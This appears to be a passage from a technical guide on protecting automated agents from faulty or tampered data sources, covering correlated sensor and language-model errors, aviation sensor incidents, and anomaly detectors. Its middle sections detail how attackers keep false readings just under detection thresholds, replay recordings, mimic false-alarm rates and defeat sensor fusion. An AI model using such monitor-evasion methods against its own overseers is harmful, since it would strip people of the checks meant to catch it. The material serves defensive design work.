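The value of β is also uncertain. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has a 37-question checklist that gives sensors a β between 1% and 10%. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the scores seem arbitrary and that even designers find many of the questions hard to answer. But even with a β of 1%, two sensors with p = 0.001 fail together about eleven times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

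A common cause consists of a root cause, which does the damage, and a coupling factor, which exposes several sensors to it. If two pressure sensors connect to a vessel through the same small pipe and solids block it, the blockage is the root cause and the shared pipe is the coupling factor. Other coupling factors include shared design, software, location, and maintenance staff.

### Two frozen vanes near Bilbao

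On 5 November 2014 an Airbus A321 took off from Bilbao in the rain with 109 people on board. It had three angle-of-attack sensors of the same model, small vanes that turn with the airflow and show the angle at which the air meets the wing. Too large an angle makes the wing stall, so the flight computers push the nose down when the reading passes a threshold. Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU (2015), reported that vanes 1 and 2 froze about eight minutes after take-off, after which the angle calculated from them stayed at about 4.5°.

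At first this did no harm, because 4.5° was a plausible angle and below the threshold. But the threshold falls as the aircraft flies faster relative to the speed of sound. Shortly before the aircraft reached 31,000 feet, the threshold had dropped to 4.2°. When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the computers lowered the nose to correct a high angle that did not exist. Lowering the nose did not move the frozen vanes, so the computers kept lowering it. The aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet a minute before the captain pulled the stick fully back and levelled it at about 27,000 feet.

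Vane 3 had been working correctly. The computers compare each reading with the mean of all three and reject any that is too far from it. This test fails when two sensors give the same false value. For example, if two vanes are stuck at 4.5° and the true angle is 1.5°, the mean is 3.5°, so the correct reading is twice as far from the mean as the false ones. The computers rejected vane 3 about a minute after the dive began. Even before that, they had not been using it to fly the aircraft, because they calculate with sensors 1 and 2 as long as both pass the test.

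The rejection also misled the people trying to help. A fault message named vane 3, so the crew consulted technicians on the ground by text message and switched off the unit that processed its data. This changed nothing, so they switched it back on. The technicians then realised that the other two vanes might have frozen. Almost an hour after the dive, the crew switched off the unit for vane 2. This disabled the automatic protection, so the captain no longer had to keep pulling on the stick, and nobody was hurt.

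Six years earlier a similar failure, with a rinse as the coupling factor, had contributed to a fatal accident. According to AIN's *A320 accident crew did not notice jammed AOA probes* (2010), maintenance workers in Perpignan had rinsed an Airbus A320 without properly protecting its vanes, and water got into two of them. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that three days later the water froze at about 32,000 feet and vanes 1 and 2 stopped moving. French investigators attributed the crash mainly to the crew's improvised test manoeuvres, which left them too busy to notice the jammed vanes.

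After the Bilbao flight, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0087* (2015) required airlines to replace the captain's and first officer's vanes if they were the type that had frozen. The replacements came from another maker and were designed to cope better with heavy rain. The directive allowed the old type to stay in the standby position. EASA gave weather resistance as its reason, but the change also meant that an aircraft could carry vanes of two designs.

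### Programs written by different people

Sources designed by different people might not share weaknesses the way identical sensors do. Software engineers tried this idea with N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority output is used. They hoped that people working separately would make different mistakes. In 1986, Knight and Leveson published a direct test of this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

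Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, a problem that originally came from an aerospace company. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment. They then ran all 27 on a million random cases and checked the results against those of another program that had already run on several million.

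Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But more than one program failed on 1,255 of the cases, while only about 126 such cases would be expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed together. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from California failed on every one of those cases. If the two had failed independently, they would probably have shared no failures, since the expected number is 0.3.

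Every common fault that the preliminary analysis found involved both universities, so bad habits learned at one university don't explain them. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer missed a case when checking whether three points lay on a line. These errors came from difficult parts of the problem, where competent people tend to make the same mistakes.

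The programs were short, their authors were mostly inexperienced, and the experiment covered only one problem. Knight and Leveson accept that the result may not carry over to other programs. They also say that several versions can still be more reliable than one, though by less than they would be if their failures were independent. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed it.

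Writing several versions of a program used to be too expensive for most projects. Language models have made it cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again. The benefit will depend on whether the models make the same mistakes as each other.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Separate sources often fail together. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards that both models in a pair got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, the pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random picking is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting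 than others, but shared errors mislead an agent that acts on the majority answer, whatever their cause.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and architecture. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, saw the same trend among 130 models. They needed a measure that allows for accuracy, because good models agree a lot simply by being right. For example, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Their measure is

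κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is what independent models of the same accuracy would show. It treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Goel and colleagues compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and κ rose with accuracy. If the trend continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a second model will catch a smaller share of them.

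How many independent opinions does a panel of models provide? Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge 1,000 pairs of sentences. They had to say whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither, and the correct label was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then used a standard formula from survey statistics:

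effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and ρ = 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven. A third of the items were ones on which people disagreed most, so some of these errors are debatable, but Kohli calculates that shared difficulty explains only 7% of the shortfall.

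The correlation varies a lot between tasks. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.96 among three models that gave trading signals, which made them equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them.

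The average correlation between pairs may understate the risk that all the sources fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including several much newer than Kohli's, on 330 mathematics problems. All the models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The size of the gap is uncertain because 17 is a small number, but Chen proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all the models fail together. For example, suppose three sources, A, B and C, have four equally likely outcomes: all three are wrong, only A is wrong, only B is wrong, or only C is wrong. Each source is wrong half the time and each pair is wrong together a quarter of the time, as if they were independent. But all three are also wrong together a quarter of the time, while independent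 sources would all be wrong an eighth of the time.

### Sharing that nobody mentions

A buyer often cannot see what sources have in common. Five price services with different names and owners can all take their prices from trades on one exchange, so a false trade there would change all five. Sensors on different aircraft, or on opposite sides of the same aircraft, can come from one faulty batch. EASA's directive repeated earlier orders to identify certain vanes by serial number and replace them. Some of these vanes were the improved model that EASA was telling airlines to fit.

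Language models can be related in the same way. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public statement linking the two. A customer who compared the models' answers to catch errors would miss nearly all the errors on such questions.

Nuclear engineers look for this kind of sharing before anything fails. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission groups components by similarities such as purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, and treats the components in each group as likely to fail together. The same method would work for data feeds, grouped by owner, upstream supplier or hosting company, if suppliers are willing to say where their data comes from.

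### When someone looks for the shared weakness

The factor β describes accidental failures. If 5% of a sensor's failures come from shared causes, an operator who worries only about accidents can reasonably treat the other 95% as harmless, but an attacker will look for a way to exploit the shared causes.

A second source protects the agent by raising C, the cost of an attack in the first section's inequality, but only if corrupting that source takes extra work. Someone using a hair dryer to heat the thermometers at two airports would have to make two trips. But if both stations run the same software and it has a flaw that lets an intruder change readings, attacking both takes little more work than attacking one.

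Many self-driving cars use sensor fusion, combining a camera with lidar, a sensor that measures distances using laser pulses. The usual argument for this is that nobody can deceive both sensors at once. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) challenged that argument by presenting single objects designed to mislead both. The researchers also 3D-printed an object and recorded it with a real camera and lidar, so the result does not rest only on simulation.

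Fusion is still useful against someone who can reach only one sensor. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) confirmed that fusion can greatly reduce the success of attacks on lidar alone. But it also describes an attack that defeats fusion by keeping the false lidar data consistent with the camera data. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan (2026) simulated coordinated false data for both sensors in 400 road scenes, which deceived a modern perception system 85.5% of the time. Khan inserted the data directly, without building any equipment, so the figure does not account for the difficulty of doing this to a moving car. Even so, these studies suggest that an attacker who understands how fusion checks whether the sensors agree can make them agree.

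### Choosing sources that differ

The remedy is to use sources with as little in common as possible. Sensors that work on different physical principles are unlikely to respond to the same disturbance in the same way. Buying from different suppliers protects against design flaws and bad batches, and using different operators protects against a careless technician, a bribed employee or a stolen password.

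Missile warning follows this rule. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* explains that the United States uses infrared satellites to track rocket plumes and long-range radars to scan for the missiles themselves. Sunlight glinting off a cloud might look like a plume to a satellite, but a radar would find no missile. The military term for confirming a warning with two kinds of sensor is dual phenomenology, and Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3* describes how US Strategic Command uses it to judge the threat from a possible launch detected from space. Confirmation takes time because a distant missile has to rise above the radar's horizon before the radar can detect it.

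Whatever combines the sources can become a common cause of failure. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* argues that China's interest in merging data from different sensors, and its optimism that AI can recognise false alarms, could undermine dual phenomenology there. If one program merges the satellite and radar data before anyone compares them, an error in that program affects the whole warning.

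Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid diversity because a mixture of equipment is more complicated and makes maintenance errors more likely. Diversity also cannot help when the quantity being measured has itself changed, as when a trader pushes up the real price that every feed reports.

Some differences between sources are also superficial. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) told a language model to use different reasoning strategies on competition mathematics so that its repeated attempts would be less alike, but this did not help. Using different models is better. When models made rough numerical estimates in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), errors correlated at 0.73 to 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.37 to 0.60 between different models. Whether the different models came from the same family made no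 clear difference.

Even when a different family does lower the correlation, the benefit can be small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. When both error rates equal a small number p, this is close to p² + ρp, so ρ plays the same part as β. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

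By the formula, cutting the models' error rates can help more than lowering ρ. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36, both models accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping ρ at 0.36 and cutting the error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. A designer who picks a weaker model because it is different may therefore end up worse off.

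Knight and Leveson drew a similar lesson from their programs. They observed that hardware engineers work out how separate designs could fail together and change them to prevent it, rather than counting on the designs to differ by chance.

### Measuring dependence

With enough past data, an operator can measure how dependent two sources are by comparing how often both were wrong together with the product of their error rates. Chen's results suggest also measuring how often all the sources were wrong together, since voting can't help then. Both measurements require the correct answers, which an agent in use usually doesn't have.

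Gorbett and colleagues found a partial way around this for language models. They give two models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", in separate questions. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, and nobody has to look up the answer. Counting these cases gives a minimum number of shared errors. The count misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it reveals least about models that rarely contradict themselves. In their example, two models accept the same false claim in 10 pairs out of 100 and contradict themselves in 6 of those, so the check reveals 6 shared errors and misses 4.

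Reliable sensors rarely fail, so there are few joint failures to count. With p = 0.001 and β = 0.05, two sensors are wrong together about once in 20,000 readings, so an operator who takes one reading a day would wait more than 50 years, on average, for a joint failure. Similarly, Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot confirm that separately written versions of a program fail independently at the very low failure rates life-critical software needs. Engineers therefore use checklists instead, even though checklists have faults.

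Past data cannot show how sources will behave under attack. Two weather stations might go ten years without a shared error even though the same contractor has the keys to both. The measured correlation between their errors would be zero, but someone could still pay the contractor to tamper with both.

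## Checking a stream of readings for anomalies

An anomaly check compares each new reading with earlier ones, so it can protect an agent that has only one source. It may also catch tampering that a comparison between sources would miss, such as when someone makes two weather stations agree on a false temperature. An attacker who knows the check can shape false readings to pass it. The check can then often do no more than limit how fast the attacker pushes the agent off course, and engineers can calculate that limit.

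### Range, rate and staleness checks

The simplest check rejects any reading outside a fixed range. For a Paris thermometer, a range of −30°C to 45°C would catch a broken cable that produces a reading of −200°C, but it would accept 21.9°C on an April evening. Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems*, write that fixed rules of this kind offer almost no protection against a stealthy attack, which is a manipulation designed to stay just below the alarm threshold. The attacker can move the real system out of range while the sensor reports a normal value.

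A rate-of-change check flags a reading that differs from the previous one by more than a set limit. If the Charles de Gaulle station reported every six minutes, a limit of 1°C per report would have flagged a rise of 5°C in twelve minutes. But someone who knew the limit could have warmed the sensor by 0.9°C per report and added the same 5°C in 36 minutes. A tight limit also flags real changes, such as the sudden drop in temperature when a storm arrives.

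The designer also has to decide what the agent should compare new readings with after it rejects one. Suppose a thermometer reports 18°C, then 23°C, then 23°C again. If the agent compares each reading with the last one it received, it rejects the first 23 and accepts the second. If it compares each reading with the last one it accepted, it rejects both and keeps rejecting later readings of 23°C, even if that is the true temperature.

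A staleness check rejects readings that are too old, such as the blockchain prices that stay in place when too few nodes respond. It can also flag a reading that hasn't changed for suspiciously long. The frozen vanes on the flight from Bilbao would have passed a range check and a rate check, because they gave a plausible angle that never changed. A check for unchanging values might have caught them, because a working vane moves slightly all the time. An attacker can evade this check by adding a little random variation to a false reading.

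### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. Three separate units supplied its angle-of-attack readings. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of Australia's transport accident investigators, explains how the flight computers filtered these readings. They normally used the average of readings 1 and 2. If either differed too much from the other two readings, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If a deviation lasted more than a second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight. Otherwise, they treated the next readings after the 1.2 seconds as valid.

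Unit 1 began sending brief false values, or spikes. Airbus reconstructed what happened next by simulation. One spike made the computers hold the angle at 2.3°. A second spike, of 50.6°, was present when the hold ended, so the computers accepted it and averaged it with the correct 2.3° from unit 2, which gave about 26°. The spike ended about 0.4 seconds later, but the computers limited how fast the average could change, so it fell gradually and remained too high for some time afterward.

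The computers responded to the 26° value by pushing the nose down to prevent a stall. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. The ATSB reports that the drop threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling and injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. A second, milder drop followed less than three minutes later.

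The filter handled a single short spike by holding the last good value, and a long one by rejecting the unit. It failed only when a second short spike arrived 1.2 seconds after the first. The design had passed peer reviews, a safety assessment and simulator tests, and this was the only known failure in more than 28 million flight hours. The ATSB found that a flaw this rare was within the certification limits for an event of this severity. But those limits apply to accidental faults. An attacker who controlled one unit's output and knew the design could have sent two spikes 1.2 seconds apart on any flight.

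Units 2 and 3 worked normally throughout, so the median of the three readings would have stayed close to the true angle. Airbus later redesigned the filter.

### Residuals and CUSUM

A model of the system can predict each reading much more closely than a fixed range does. For a water tank, the model is

h(k+1) = h(k) + (inflow − outflow) / area

where h(k) is the water level at step k, the flows are volumes per step, and the area is that of the tank's base. If 10 litres a second flow into a tank with a base of 2 square metres and nothing flows out, the level should rise by 5 mm each second. If the sensor reports a rise of only 1 mm, the reading is 4 mm below the prediction. This difference between reading and prediction is called the residual, r(k). Where nobody knows the equations, engineers can fit a model to past readings instead.

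Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, divide the tests that engineers apply to residuals into two kinds. A stateless test considers only the latest residual and raises an alarm when

|r(k)| > τ

where τ is the threshold. A stateful test also takes earlier residuals into account. The best-known example is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which keeps a running total that starts at zero:

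S(k+1) = max(0, S(k) + |r(k)| − δ)

The check raises an alarm when the running total S exceeds its own threshold τ, then resets S to zero. The allowance δ is slightly larger than the average size of the residual in normal operation, so S keeps falling back towards zero when nothing is wrong.

Suppose δ is 0.02 and τ is 0.5, and a sensor develops an error that makes every residual 0.05. Each step adds 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03 to the total, which passes 0.5 on the 17th step. A stateless test with a threshold of 0.3 would never raise an alarm.

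### What an attacker can do without raising an alarm

Urbina and colleagues assume an attacker who controls a sensor and knows the model, the test and the threshold τ. If the operator lowers the threshold, the attacker sends smaller errors. Against a stateless test, the attacker can make every reading differ from the prediction by τ without raising an alarm. Against CUSUM, the first false reading can be off by τ + δ, which raises the total from zero to τ, and each later reading can be off by δ, which keeps the total at τ.

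In the tank model, each prediction starts from the last reported level, so a false reading shifts the next prediction by the same amount and the errors add up. Over 100 steps, a stateless test with a threshold of 0.3 allows a total deviation of 100 × 0.3, or 30. CUSUM with τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.02 allows 0.52 + 99 × 0.02, or 2.5.

The errors do not accumulate if the prediction is based on data the attacker can't alter. If an agent predicts the temperature at one airport from nearby stations that the attacker hasn't tampered with, the stateless test keeps the reading within 0.3 of the prediction, however long the attack lasts.

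When errors do add up, CUSUM limits how fast an attacker can increase the deviation but not how large it can become. At 0.02 per step, the deviation still reaches 30 after 1,475 steps. The delay is useful only if an independent check exposes the error in the meantime, such as a technician measuring the water level with a dipstick.

A smaller δ slows the attacker further, but if δ is below the average residual in normal operation, the total climbs steadily and raises false alarms. To use a smaller δ without causing these alarms, an operator needs a model that predicts the readings more accurately.

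### How false alarms set the threshold

A check that runs every second and wrongly flags 0.1% of good readings will produce about 86 false alarms a day. The same rate produces far fewer false alarms at a weather station that reports every six minutes, so Urbina and colleagues prefer to state the average time between false alarms. This measure also suits CUSUM better, since CUSUM may need several readings to reach a decision.

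A check that runs every second must wrongly flag no more than one good reading in 86,400 to keep false alarms to one a day. If the residuals follow a normal distribution, this requires a stateless threshold of about 4.4 standard deviations, compared with about 3.3 for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The higher threshold lets a stealthy attacker send errors that are a third larger at every step. Real residuals often include more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, in which case the threshold has to be higher still.

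Checking more signals also produces more false alarms. A plant that checked 1,000 signals separately every second, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check, would average one false alarm a second.

### Attacks on a water treatment plant

Urbina and colleagues tried both kinds of test on a room-sized plant that purifies water in six stages. In one stage, a controller keeps the water close to pH 7 by turning an acid pump on when the pH reading rises above 7.05 and off when it falls below 6.95. If the pH falls below 5, the acid damages filter membranes, pipes and sensors. The plant's network didn't authenticate messages, so the researchers could insert a device that changed readings and commands in transit.

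The first attacks were crude. In one, a falsely high pH reading kept the acid pump running, and both tests raised an alarm. In another, the pump ignored the command to stop but reported that it had stopped, and only CUSUM raised an alarm. CUSUM also easily caught several random attacks, so a conventional evaluation would have given it a detection rate of 100%.

The detection rate is zero by definition against an attacker who adapts to the test, so Urbina and colleagues propose plotting the most damage an undetected attacker can do per unit of time against the average time between false alarms instead. One detector is better than another if it allows less damage for the same frequency of false alarms.

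By this measure, the quality of the model made a large difference. A stealthy attacker could push the pH below 5 in less than three minutes against either of two simpler models, but needed more than five minutes against the most detailed one. None of the models could keep the pH above 5 indefinitely.

In a separate experiment, researchers tried to make a tank overflow. The controller closed the inlet when the reported level reached 0.8 metres, and the tank overflowed at 1.1 metres, so the attacker had to make the sensor read 0.3 metres too low. They did this by reporting a level that rose more slowly than the real one. With the stateless test, undetected attacks could spill a lot of water unless the threshold was so low that it caused a great many false alarms. CUSUM was clearly better. It prevented a spill with a threshold that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes, though that is still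 eight or nine a day for a single tank.

Urbina and colleagues also recorded network traffic at a large American water utility with more than 100 controllers. CUSUM again constrained the attacker more than the stateless test did. Using a second, closely related signal to help predict the first constrained the attacker further, provided the attacker controlled only one of the two. Even so, most of the earlier research they reviewed had used stateless tests.

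### Later tests of stealthy attacks

Umsonst and Sandberg (2021), in *Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems*, compared the two kinds of test on a small teaching device with two heaters, which a controller kept at about 40°C. They set both tests to give, in theory, one false alarm every 20 readings, then ran half-hour attacks designed to do as much harm as possible without raising an alarm. The attack raised the temperature of one heater by about 18°C with a stateless test, and by 3.6°C with a stateful test based on a weighted average of recent residuals. At one reading a second, that means a false alarm every 20 seconds. A real operator would need higher thresholds, which would let the attacker do more harm in both cases.

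The experiment also showed that an attacker needs to know more than the design to stay hidden. The residual depends on the controller's internal estimate of the temperatures, which the attacker couldn't read directly, so it first had to listen to the sensors for five minutes and work out the estimate from their readings. Against the stateful test, it then needed another two minutes to work out the test's running average.

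When Umsonst and Sandberg used a controller that also adds up past errors, as many industrial controllers do, the attacker listened for half an hour and still couldn't match the controller's internal state exactly. The attack then set off the alarm, but it also raised the temperature by 14°C. The second controller was therefore safer only if somebody acted on the alarm. An attacker who learned this controller's internal state in some other way could do more harm than with the first controller.

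Stealthy attacks can leave other traces. During the worst attacks in this experiment, the output of the test stayed almost exactly at the threshold, which an operator looking at a graph would probably have noticed. Hashemi and colleagues point out that an attack that never raises an alarm also stops the usual false alarms, and their absence could look suspicious.

Bonczek and Bezzo (2020), in *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks*, check for this kind of trace automatically by counting how often the size of the residual falls above or below a reference value. If the reference is the median in normal operation, ten successive independent residuals have a 1 in 1,024 chance of all being above it, but an attacker who keeps every residual just under the alarm threshold will produce such a run every time. Bonczek and Bezzo combined this count with CUSUM and tested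 it in simulations of a ground vehicle.

An attacker who knows about the extra check can try to satisfy it too. Hashemi and colleagues describe an attack that raises alarms at exactly the normal false-alarm rate. If the operator considers only how often the alarm sounds, the readings that trigger it can be as far from the truth as the attacker likes. An operator who dismisses expected false alarms without checking their size is therefore worse off than one who gets no alarms.

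A detector could also change its threshold at random. *Feasibility of Randomized Detector Tuning for Attack Impact Mitigation* (Anand, Hassan and Sandberg, 2025) examines when this reduces the harm from a stealthy attack. Suppose one threshold gives a false alarm every 10 hours and allows 2 units of damage, while another gives one every 30 hours and allows 6. Choosing between them with equal probability allows 4 units on average. Anand and colleagues compare this with a fixed threshold that gives a false alarm every 20 hours. Switching reduces the damage if the fixed threshold allows 5 units, but increases it if the fixed threshold allows 3.

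They prove that switching does better in this comparison under certain conditions, for both a stateless test and CUSUM. They also give an example with a single sensor in which a fixed threshold is better. The evidence is entirely theoretical and numerical, and the comparison is biased towards switching. An operator who spends half the time at each threshold will get four false alarms in 60 hours, or one every 15 hours rather than every 20. A fixed threshold that gave a false alarm every 15 hours would allow less damage than the one used in the comparison, so some of the apparent benefit of switching would disappear.

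### False data that fits the model

The limits on stealthy attacks assume that a false reading changes the residual. In some systems an attacker can choose false data that leaves it exactly as it was. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how to do this to the software that control centres use to work out the condition of a power grid. A simplified model of the grid is

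z = Hx + e

where x is the list of numbers that describe the state of the grid, z is the list of meter readings, H gives what the meters should read in each state, and e is measurement error. The software finds the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best, then raises an alarm if the remaining difference, z − Hx̂, is too large.

Suppose an attacker wants to shift the estimate by c. The attacker adds Hc to the readings, which is what the meters would show if the state really had changed by c. The best estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the residual is

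(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The c terms cancel, so the residual is the same as before the attack, and lowering the threshold doesn't help.

Suppose one meter measures a quantity x and another measures 2x. If x is 10, they read 10 and 20. An attacker who raises only the first reading to 13 leaves a mismatch, because no value of x fits both 13 and 20. But if the attacker also raises the second to 26, both readings fit x = 13.

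As with the moving systems described earlier, the attacker has to control every meter that would respond to the false change, but that can be a small number even in a large grid. Liu, Ning and Reiter simulated a standard test grid with 1,122 meters and found that an attacker could usually set one chosen state variable to a false value by controlling 10 of them.

Such an attack would be hard to carry out on a real grid. The attacker would need to know the grid's current layout, which changes with maintenance and breakdowns and is normally available only inside control centres. Many of the meters are in protected substations. The simplified model also becomes less accurate for large grids, and experienced operators might notice something wrong.

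The test that Liu, Ning and Reiter defeated considers each set of readings separately. If a test also models how the grid changes over time, an attacker's false state must follow plausibly from the one before. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (Kurt, Yılmaz and Wang, 2018) presents tests of this kind, based on CUSUM, that also estimate which meters the attacker has changed and by how much. But the paper also describes stealthy attacks on CUSUM-based tests and proposes further checks against those attacks. If an attacker introduces the false state slowly enough, each step will look like normal variation.

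Someone who controls all the sensors and all the equipment can avoid even this limit. Urbina and colleagues note that such an attacker can report exactly what the model predicts while driving the real system into any state.

### Replayed readings and watermarks

An attacker who has no model of the system can record the sensors during normal operation and play the recording back during the attack. The recording contains real readings with realistic noise, so it will usually pass the check if the system runs steadily. The computer worm Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant this way, changing their speed while the plant's monitoring system received recorded readings.

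Authenticated messages with serial numbers prevent replay over a network, but not if the attacker has taken over the device that signs the readings. In 2009, Mo and Sinopoli proposed another defence, physical watermarking, in which the controller adds a small, secret random signal to its commands and checks whether the readings respond to it. *Revisiting a Watermark-based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber-Physical Attacks*, by Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro, later re-examined the security of this scheme.

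For example, a controller could vary a heater's power slightly at random every minute and use a model to predict the small temperature changes that should follow. If an attacker replays yesterday's readings, they will contain the effects of yesterday's variations, which do not match today's. Sensor noise hides most of the effect in any one minute, so the check must combine evidence from many readings. Stronger variations reveal a replay sooner but make the temperature less steady. In *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks*, Liu, Yan and colleagues use optimisation to look for the signal that gives the best compromise.

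Watermarking is weaker against an attacker who can read the controller's commands as they are sent. The attacker can feed those commands, including their random variations, into a model of the system and report the response a real sensor would have shown. According to *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems*, earlier watermark designs assumed that attackers would not use live access in this way. The paper proposes a more robust watermark for attackers who can read some but not all of the commands and readings.

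Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues argue more generally in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* that a check that only observes can fail against an attacker who knows the model and has access to enough of the inputs and outputs. They say the defender should instead act on the system in a way the attacker can't predict.

Umsonst and Sandberg's heater experiment supports this. They added random noise to the controller's internal calculations and assumed the attacker knew its statistical distribution but not its values. The attacker could no longer work out the controller's internal state exactly, and the stateless test raised an alarm almost as soon as the main attack began. Without the noise, the same kind of attack had gone undetected for half an hour. In normal operation, the noise made the heater power slightly more erratic but had little effect on the temperature.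 The attack still heated the device by about 18°C because nothing in the experiment acted on the alarm.

A watermark works only if the agent's actions affect what its source measures. A controller can vary a heater's power and watch the thermometer, but a betting market can't change the weather in Paris. An agent that reads web pages can't use this kind of watermark, and it has no physical model to predict what a legitimate page will contain. Developers instead train classifiers to recognise suspicious text, but attackers can study those too.

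## Limits on the size and rate of actions

The worst attack on Umsonst and Sandberg's heaters raised the temperature by about 18°C whether or not an alarm went off. A low enough cap on the heaters' power would have reduced the rise in both cases. A limit like this restricts what the agent does regardless of what the source reports, so it works even if nobody notices the false reading. However wrong the reading is, the harm stays within a bound that the designer can calculate in advance. The limit also lowers G, the attacker's gain in the first section's inequality, so it can make some attacks not worth attempting.

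### How a limit bounds the loss

A cap on the size of each action limits the total only if the number of actions is also limited. If an agent pays a refund of up to $1,000 whenever a data feed reports a failed delivery, someone who falsifies the feed could still collect $50,000 through fifty refunds. The original flight software of the Boeing 737 MAX had the same weakness, as a later section explains.

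Suppose the agent can make at most six payments an hour. Then

loss ≤ cap per action × actions per hour × hours until someone intervenes

If an agent can make six payments an hour of up to $1,000 each, and someone intervenes after eight hours, it can lose at most $48,000. Adding a $10,000 cap on the day's total payments limits the loss to that amount, and the agent stops paying when it reaches the cap, even if nobody has noticed a problem.

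If the daily total resets at midnight, an attacker who starts at 8 pm can take $10,000 before midnight and another $10,000 after it. A total that covers the previous 24 hours prevents this. But an attack that stays hidden for 30 days can still take $300,000, because a total that resets automatically limits only the rate of loss. Only a total that a person has to reset limits the overall loss from an undetected attack.

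A fast agent can do a lot of damage even if someone intervenes quickly. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), in which the SEC, the US stock-market regulator, explained a new rule for brokers, gives an example. A faulty trading program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. Each order is worth only $6,000, but if nobody notices for two minutes, the program sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million in total.

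Delaying each action gives people time to cancel it. If the refund agent holds every payment for six hours and someone intervenes after eight, only the payments from the first two hours have gone out, so the loss is at most $12,000 even without a daily cap. A delay helps only if someone checks the held payments against a source other than the false feed.

Reversible actions need less protection. A shop can sometimes recover a mistaken refund, but nobody can take insulin back out of a patient.

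### Dosing insulin from one glucose sensor

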